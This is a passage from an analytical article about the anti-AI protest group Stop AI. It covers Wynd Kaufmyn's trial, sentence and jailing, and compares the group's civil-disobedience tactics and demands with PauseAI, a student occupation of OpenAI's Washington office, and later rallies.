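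Prosecutors lost little from the dismissal, because this charge had the lightest maximum penalty of the four. Many later reports overlooked the dismissal. In August, Democracy Now! still listed "interfering with a business" among the charges for which Kaufmyn was in jail. Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) listed only the other three, which is correct if Mishaan's account is right.

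### The sentence

The court had scheduled sentencing for June 22. Kaufmyn got 14 days in jail and had to pay fines and fees, though she could do 128 hours of community service instead. She also had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters.

Mishaan expected her client to spend seven days in jail, because each day there counted as two. That would make the community service the longer punishment, since 128 hours comes to 16 eight-hour days.

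The sentence was light compared with the maximum, and shorter than Kaufmyn had expected. But she had sat outside a closed office, and her sentence was still about half of what the Golden Gate Bridge protesters, who had stranded hundreds of people, got two months later.

By that comparison, 14 days seems neither harsh nor especially lenient. Begert's reasons have not been published. He could have ordered community service alone for a retired teacher whose protest had injured nobody. But Stop AI had kept returning to OpenAI after earlier arrests, and a judge who wanted to discourage another blockade might well have thought a fine insufficient.

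The court did not treat Kaufmyn as a danger to the public. She remained free for 66 days between the announcement of the verdict and her surrender, long enough to protest, give interviews and help plan the group's next campaign. This fits poorly with District Attorney Brooke Jenkins's description of the verdict as a rejection of protesters who endanger public safety.

### The 20-yard order and a possible appeal

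The order to stay 20 yards (60 feet) away would let Kaufmyn protest within sight of OpenAI, perhaps from across the street. But it would keep her off the sidewalk closest to the doors, where officers had offered to let the protest continue on the day of the blockade.

Mishaan said she planned to challenge the order at the next court date. Her best argument is probably that it forbids peaceful speech on public property as well as blockades. Prosecutors could answer that courts may put limits on a convicted person that they could not put on others, and that keeping Kaufmyn a short distance from a door she helped block is a modest limit. A judge could address both concerns by barring Kaufmyn from the entrances but letting her use the sidewalk.

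No ruling on the challenge or appeal against the conviction had become public by early December 2026. People convicted of misdemeanors in California generally have 30 days to appeal and can usually stay out of jail while the appeal is pending. Kaufmyn's surrender therefore suggests she was not trying to avoid the jail term, and she may have wanted to serve it for the publicity.

An appeal might have had some chance if Begert had refused to let jurors consider mistake of law. But under *Hsiung*, that error would most clearly affect the trespass conviction. The conviction for refusing to disperse would probably stand, and it alone could have supported the same sentence.

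By the time of the sentencing, Kaufmyn was shifting her attention to City Hall. She hoped to win over Rafael Mandelman, the president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, whom she knew from his time on the board of City College. She told Gazetteer SF that he had once attended her divorce party. The supervisors cannot ban AGI worldwide, but they are easier to reach than OpenAI's executives, and the order does not bar her from standing outside City Hall.

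### A week in jail

Kaufmyn turned 69 on August 13, the day before she went to jail. *At 69, she's the first person jailed for protesting AI* describes her altering an old pair of jeans that day while she talked with reporters (Shugerman, 2026). She also bought coffee and doughnuts for the supporters coming to see her off, and planned to have dinner with friends at a favorite restaurant in Oakland.

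Kaufmyn was due at the Hall of Justice on Bryant Street on Friday morning. She had told reporters that she was "not the one that should be in jail." The following Wednesday, Democracy Now! recorded a short statement she gave by phone from San Francisco County Jail.

In the statement, she said that AI systems would eventually take control and might kill everyone. She also described harms that she said were already happening, including Israel's use of AI to find targets in Gaza, government surveillance, lost jobs and suicides. She said the heads of AI companies knew the risks and carried on because they expected to upload their minds and become immortal.

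That last claim weakened her case. She could have quoted Altman and others, who have publicly acknowledged the danger. But she offered no evidence that they were all acting out of a wish to live forever, and listeners who had never heard of Stop AI had little reason to believe it.

Kaufmyn's statement lasted a minute or two and introduced a longer interview with Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which lobbies lawmakers to prohibit superintelligence. He explained how AI systems are trained and why he thinks developers may lose control of them. Kaufmyn's jailing had brought extinction risk to a national program, but Leahy, who had not broken any law, made most of the argument.

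If the sentence ran as Mishaan had calculated, Kaufmyn left jail on August 20 or 21.

### Supporters and critics

Some supporters called Kaufmyn the "Rosa Parks of AI Risk," according to Khan's statement for the human rights group HRRC, *AI Safety Protester Jailed* (2026). Like Parks, Kaufmyn was an experienced activist before her arrest. She had spent decades protesting nuclear weapons and American policy in Central America, among other things.

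The comparison with Rosa Parks is limited. Parks disobeyed the segregation rules she wanted to end, while Kaufmyn has no objection to laws against trespassing. Parks's arrest also set off a bus boycott by most of Montgomery's Black residents, whereas about 20 people gathered at City Hall to hear Kaufmyn announce her sentence.

Khan condemned the imprisonment and urged the authorities not to punish peaceful activists disproportionately. Nobody had accused Kaufmyn of violence. But the police had been willing to let the protest continue on the sidewalk, so the case was more about where she sat and what she blocked than about what she said. A week in jail is a fairly ordinary punishment for refusing to stop blocking a door that other people had chained, though it would be severe for sitting down alone.

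Jenkins had taken a different view in June, when she said that all other rights depend on public safety and thanked the police for their work "to fairly accommodate the protest."

### Whether she was the first person jailed

Newspapers and websites in several countries described Kaufmyn's case as a first, but their claims differed. Shugerman's headline called her "the first person jailed for protesting AI." The International Business Times UK headline was equally definite, though its article and Democracy Now! said only that people believed she was the first. Al Bawaba called her case the first conviction for anti-AI activity.

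Reichstadter was jailed for protesting AI before Kaufmyn was, by any everyday meaning of the word. He was arrested in December 2025 after going to OpenAI to protest against AI, and he spent at least one night in the county jail more than eight months before Kaufmyn surrendered.

The main difference is that Reichstadter was in jail for allegedly violating a judge's order and had not been convicted, while Kaufmyn went to jail as punishment after a jury found her guilty. ynet came closer to this distinction when it described her as apparently the first person *sent* to jail over a protest aimed specifically at AI development.

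Even that is hard to verify because other people were protesting too. On August 10, four days before her surrender, police removed 13 students from OpenAI's Washington office after a two-hour occupation, according to Wilkins's *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (2026). Wilkins's *The Number of Regular People Being Arrested for Protesting Data Centers* (2026) reported that police had also been arresting people across the United States at protests against data centers.

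People who are arrested are not always sentenced to jail, and many opponents of data centers care more about water, noise or electricity bills than about superintelligence. But some of them also object to AI, and nobody keeps a worldwide list of their court cases, so someone may have served a few days in a county jail without news coverage. Al Bawaba's claim about the first conviction is even weaker, since an earlier protester who pleaded guilty and paid a fine without press attention would disprove it.

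Kaufmyn is the first person publicly known to have served a jail sentence for a protest against the development of AI. She may not have spent the most time in jail for one, even within Stop AI. Reichstadter's release date is not public, and if the county held him for more than a week, he spent longer in jail than she did.

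## How Stop AI differs from PauseAI and other protest groups

PauseAI requires its protesters to obey the law, a rule that would have kept Wynd Kaufmyn out of jail. Stop AI and PauseAI both fear human extinction, and reporters often mention them together. But they disagree about what to demand, whom to pressure, whether to break the law and how to talk about the people who build AI.

| | Stop AI | PauseAI |
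|---|---|---|
| Demand | A permanent ban on AGI and superintelligence | A pause on the most powerful general-purpose systems until they are safe and under democratic control |
| Main target | AI companies' offices, and more recently City Hall | Governments, which it wants to sign a treaty |
| Breaking the law | Acceptable if nonviolent | Forbidden at its protests |
| Tone toward AI company staff | Often insulting, softer since late 2025 | Respectful, as its rules require |

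### A joint protest and a split

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. Goldman reported that the group held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. It later grew into a network of national groups.

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter met through PauseAI. On February 12, 2024, Kirchner, then using the name No AGI, helped organize a protest at OpenAI that PauseAI listed as a joint "PauseAI / No AGI" event. The only demand in the listing was "a pause on dangerous AI development."

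Both sides give similar reasons for the break, which seems to have been over tactics. PauseAI told Transformer that its leaders had not allowed Reichstadter and Kirchner "to do illegal direct actions." Morgan, who interviewed Reichstadter, wrote that the two men had bonded over the idea of civil resistance. Neither account mentions a quarrel about whether a ban should be permanent.

Since then, PauseAI has mostly tried to distance itself from Stop AI. After Kirchner disappeared, it said it "has no affiliation with him or his organization." Some of its supporters complained when Transformer described both groups as opposed to AI. One wrote that PauseAI was "anti-AGI," which he called completely different from being anti-AI, although that label also describes Stop AI.

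Stop AI's best-known complaints are about the wider AI safety community. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, the group's organizer criticized people "standing on the sidelines worrying we could all die soon." Transformer reported that the writer Emile Torres, one of Stop AI's most prominent supporters, is also a leading critic of AI safety and of effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that funds much of the field. Torres has called effective altruism "sort of a cult."

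### A pause with a condition

PauseAI wants the world to halt development of the most advanced AI "until we know how to do it safely and under democratic control." Its *FAQ* sets a stricter condition, that the AI be "provably safe."

Stop AI argues that nobody can ever prove this. If it is right, PauseAI's pause would never end, and the two demands would amount to the same thing. They would differ only if researchers solved the safety problem, because companies could then resume work under PauseAI's policy but not under Stop AI's.

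The condition also affects who is willing to join. Most people in PauseAI consider themselves techno-optimists, according to its FAQ, and many work in AI development. Someone who hopes AI will one day cure diseases can still support a pause, but Stop AI asks its supporters to give up that hope for good.

The groups also disagree about the AI that people already use. PauseAI wrote, in response to an FAQ question about GPT-4, that current models were not an existential threat and that almost all existing AI would stay legal. Stop AI wants governments to destroy such models and ban AI-generated text, while PauseAI uses AI to translate its website and warns its members against "purity spirals."

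PauseAI is also less attached to its demand. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes call the pause "an instrument, not our end goal," and write that the group would support a better way to prevent catastrophe if one appeared. Maxime Fournes is PauseAI's chief executive.

### Companies and governments

Both groups want governments to act, and both protest outside AI companies. PauseAI uses those protests to show politicians how many voters care. In February 2026, it held a conference at the European Parliament, where Saskia Bricmont, a member of the parliament, agreed with the group but asked for more public support, according to da Rui and Fournes. They concluded that politicians who already agree still need to hear from constituents before they will risk acting.

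Stop AI also hopes to build a mass movement, but it designed its blockades to obstruct a company. A blockade needs only a few people, which suits a group of Stop AI's size. PauseAI's approach works only with large numbers of people, which the group doesn't have yet. Da Rui and Fournes report that PauseAI has an organized presence in more than 15 countries, built on less than $600,000 over three years, but its largest protest, in London, drew 300 people.

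The groups also have different plans for China, whose companies might keep developing AI if American ones stopped. PauseAI wants a treaty that China would also sign, with enough enforcement for each country to trust that the others had stopped. Stop AI plans to win in the United States first and then help people in China and Russia peacefully resist their governments, writing that "we should be prepared to die in that peaceful resistance."

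PauseAI's proposed treaty would be difficult to achieve because rival governments would have to agree to it and let others check their compliance. Stop AI's plan is much less plausible because it depends on a few activists in California helping to organize mass resistance in two authoritarian countries, and Chinese companies could keep developing AI until that resistance succeeded. Other protesters have preferred a treaty. Middlebrook (2026) reported in *Protest calls for AI treaty* that marchers in November demanded that the United States and China end their AI "Cold War."

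### Reasons for obeying or breaking the law

PauseAI's code of conduct requires protesters to promise to comply with "all applicable local, regional, and national laws" and to follow police instructions that don't conflict with their rights or safety. Under the police-instruction rule, the people at OpenAI's doors in February 2025 would have had to move to the sidewalk when officers asked.

Because people often dismiss its fears, PauseAI tells members to be "extra careful to not look crazy." It also says in its FAQ that most people support peaceful protest and that there is no evidence of a backlash unless a protest turns violent. That is a good reason to avoid violence, but it doesn't rule out a peaceful sit-in that breaks a trespass law.

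Da Rui and Fournes offer a better reason, based on a theory by the activist Bill Moyer. He thought that a successful movement needs people in four roles:

- Citizens treat concern about the problem as normal.
- Reformers work inside institutions and draft policy.
- Change agents organize ordinary people.
- Rebels force the issue onto the public agenda through defiance.

PauseAI sees itself as a change agent. Da Rui and Fournes argue that if the public mistook it for a rebel, it would lose credibility and ordinary people would find it harder to take part. A nurse who could lose her license over a conviction might go to a lawful march but stay away from a group known for arrests.

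Under Moyer's theory, a movement can also stall without rebels, and da Rui and Fournes include radical activists among the groups that need one another. PauseAI might therefore benefit from Stop AI's blockades while refusing any involvement in them. It says it will not ally with anyone it expects to encourage violence or to use tactics that undermine its long-term goals. Da Rui and Fournes admit that Moyer's theory is only a rule of thumb, so it can't settle whether blockades help.

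Another advantage of a ban on lawbreaking is that it is easy to apply. Elmore could expel two men who wanted to break the law without deciding which laws they might reasonably break, whereas a group that accepts some crimes has to keep deciding which ones to allow.

Stop AI breaks the law mainly because it thinks there is too little time for anything slower. In its proposal, the group concedes that peaceful civil disobedience "may not work either" but says it is worth trying "if we are all going to die." The organizer gave another reason in 2024, when he described the blockades as a signal to worried people that they could act too.

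The group also points to Just Stop Oil, a British climate campaign that blocked roads and company entrances. Stop AI says the campaign ended new oil and gas licenses in Britain with support from far less than 1% of the population. But the Labour Party had promised to stop issuing new licenses before it won the 2024 election, and Stop AI offers no evidence that the roadblocks led to that promise. If Just Stop Oil did end new licenses with so little support, Stop AI may not need the 3.5% of the population it hopes to recruit.

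### Insults and respect

PauseAI's code of conduct forbids "physical or verbal aggression" and requires respect for everyone, including bystanders and the police. After the attack on Sam Altman's home, the group explained in *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* that it avoids personal attacks because it considers them unethical, whether or not they would help. It also has a practical reason: Fournes and many of the group's staff and volunteers used to work in the technology industry, and they hope others will change their minds as they did.

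Stop AI promises in its proposal that it "will never turn violent" and will condemn anyone who does, but it sets no rule against insults. In February 2025, one of its protesters jumped on stage at an effective altruism conference and called Neil Buddy Shah, chair of the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, a "fucking murderer," Transformer reported. That April, a protester shouted at an event with Yoshua Bengio, who shares many of the group's fears. When someone on X asked about the group's finances, its account replied, "We are fucking poor, you dumb bitch," according to Techdirt.

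Stop AI's tone softened after Kirchner disappeared. The group ended 2025 with a "Vigil for Humanity" at San Francisco City Hall, where a speaker asked people to pray for the employees of AI companies, saying, "We think their lives are sacred and important too." Kaufmyn told Morgan that members of Extinction Rebellion, a climate group known for civil disobedience, were mentoring Stop AI in "regenerative culture," which emphasizes members caring for one another.

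PauseAI has also had a dispute over tone. In 2026, it withdrew its endorsement of Elmore's PauseAI US, a separate organization. Readers commenting under *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* quoted PauseAI's statement about people at AI companies: "We do not attack their character. We do not make humans the problem." One reader said Elmore had called for a "Nuremberg Trial" of all AI company employees. Another defended such trials as ordinary justice, and a third called it "absurd" to treat criticism of someone's character as a kind of violence.

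Elmore expelled Stop AI's founders because they wanted to break the law, then lost PauseAI's support over how she talked about people. Groups can obey the law and still be harsh toward their opponents. In tone, Elmore may be closer to Kirchner than to Fournes. Kirchner wanted people found guilty of trying to build superintelligence to be tried for attempted murder.

### Thirty days outside Anthropic

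Reichstadter also held a hunger strike, which was confrontational but blocked nobody's way. On September 1, 2025, he set up a folding chair near an entrance to Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters, next to a chalkboard that read "Anthropic: Stop the Race to General Intelligence!" He called on the company's managers, directors and employees to stop their work immediately and repair the harm they had done. He took only vitamins and electrolytes for the next 30 days.

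Anthropic's employees could come and go as usual, but they might have to walk past a man who was refusing to eat because of their work. A hunger strike physically harms the protester and relies on other people's consciences or on publicity.

The hunger strike got more publicity than most of Stop AI's blockades. Within days, Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, started his own outside Google DeepMind's headquarters in London. Transformer counted three people on hunger strike at AI companies that month. Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge covered the protests. Anthropic and DeepMind did not respond, according to Morgan.

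Like the blockades, the strike therefore failed to get what Reichstadter had asked for. But others copied it within days, and nobody ended up in court over it. It meant going hungry for a month, which few people would or should accept. Reichstadter was no gentler afterward, and wrote of a "malignant conspiracy against the safety and security of the human race."

It is unclear whether the hunger strike counts as a Stop AI protest. Morgan wrote that Reichstadter had left the group the month before, while Gazetteer SF later attributed the strike to a member. Either way, it would not have broken PauseAI's rule about obeying the law.

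More than a year later, Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, still saw a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates think the problem is and how open they are to drastic measures. The gap does not prove that they are insincere, because people can believe that a danger is urgent and still doubt that going hungry or getting arrested would reduce it.

### The occupation in Washington

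On August 10, 2026, more than 30 student activists occupied the lobby of the Gallup Building in Washington, which houses an OpenAI lobbying office called "The Workshop." They unfurled a banner reading "Stop Stealing Our Future" and held signs reading "OpenAI Bought My Senator." After two hours, police arrested 13 of them for "unlawful entry," according to a police report obtained by Wilkins.

The climate group Sunrise Movement and QuitGPT, a campaign against OpenAI's chatbot, organized the protest. They and the Young Democratic Socialists of America had just trained students to organize on their campuses, according to Common Dreams (2026). The occupation was one of many actions planned in more than 20 states that month to make politicians "Dump Big Tech."

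Raya Gupta, one of the students' organizers, said her generation had no guarantee of jobs after college or of clean drinking water, and that technology companies kept buying elections. Sunrise's director, Aru Shiney-Ajay, accused technology billionaires of polluting the planet and spending millions on "legalized bribes" to avoid regulation. A political action committee that supports the AI industry was expected to spend $200 million on that year's midterm elections.

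The tactic was much like Stop AI's. A few dozen people went to an OpenAI office, some accepted the risk of arrest, and the police removed them within hours. Stop AI is therefore no longer the only group whose members break the law at OpenAI's offices.

Stop AI's motive still sets it apart from the students. In their published statements, neither Gupta nor Shiney-Ajay mentioned extinction or superintelligence, or asked for a ban on AGI. OpenAI could address some of the students' main complaints by ending its political spending and reducing its data centers' water use, but Stop AI would object to the company just as strongly.

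The students also chose a place that suited their complaint. They objected to OpenAI's influence over politicians and occupied a building where the company lobbies them. The doors Stop AI blocked were less closely connected to the AI training the group opposes.

Stop AI and Sunrise have had more in common since Stop AI broadened its message beyond extinction. Kaufmyn told Morgan that she wanted people from "every walk of life to stand up to these billionaires." Sunrise's members could easily agree with that. But a broader message might make it harder for the public to tell what Stop AI wants, because someone worried about water bills may not want to ban AGI forever.

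### Larger rallies in fall 2026

By then, other people were also protesting over extinction. Gazetteer SF's *Faced with global extinction, anti-AI protestors ask Anthropic to ‘please stop’* (2026) reports that more than 100 people gathered in San Francisco on November 19, 2026, the day Anthropic went public, to ask the company to "please stop." That was about five times as many as had come to hear Kaufmyn announce her sentence. The previous month, activists had rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters as part of a nationwide protest for a freeze on rapid AI development and more thoughtful regulation from Congress, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026).

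Stop AI is still unusual in combining a fear of extinction, a demand for a permanent ban and a willingness to break the law. The growth of these rallies is encouraging for its cause, but it also weakens the claim that only a blockade can get people's attention.

### Stop AI's turn to City Hall

Stop AI was moving away from blockades too. By June 2026, it had begun demonstrating outside San Francisco City Hall because its organizers wanted legislators to stop AI companies. Kaufmyn hoped to convince every member of the Board of Supervisors.

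Gazetteer SF reported that the change had begun before the court's order to stay away from OpenAI, so the order does not explain it. The vigil at City Hall had taken place about six months earlier. But the leaders may not all have had the same plan. As recently as April, Valerie Sizemore told Goldman that the group was still focused on protests at AI companies' headquarters.

The new target makes sense for a group that wants a ban, because only governments can impose one. It also brings Stop AI closer to PauseAI's strategy of pressuring elected officials. The supervisors could pass a resolution asking Congress to ban AGI. The resolution would have no legal force, but support from the city where OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered would be worth having.

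To get it, Stop AI would need the kind of public support that da Rui and Fournes describe. A crowd of 20 gives a supervisor little reason to take on two of the city's most important companies. The group is also based in Oakland, whose residents can't vote in San Francisco.

By early December 2026, no one had reported a hearing or vote on Stop AI's demand, or a new Stop AI blockade since February 2025. It is unclear whether the group helped organize the larger rallies in fall 2026. Kaufmyn still supported civil disobedience when she spoke to Morgan in early 2026, so the group seems to have changed its tactics without adopting PauseAI's rule against breaking the law.
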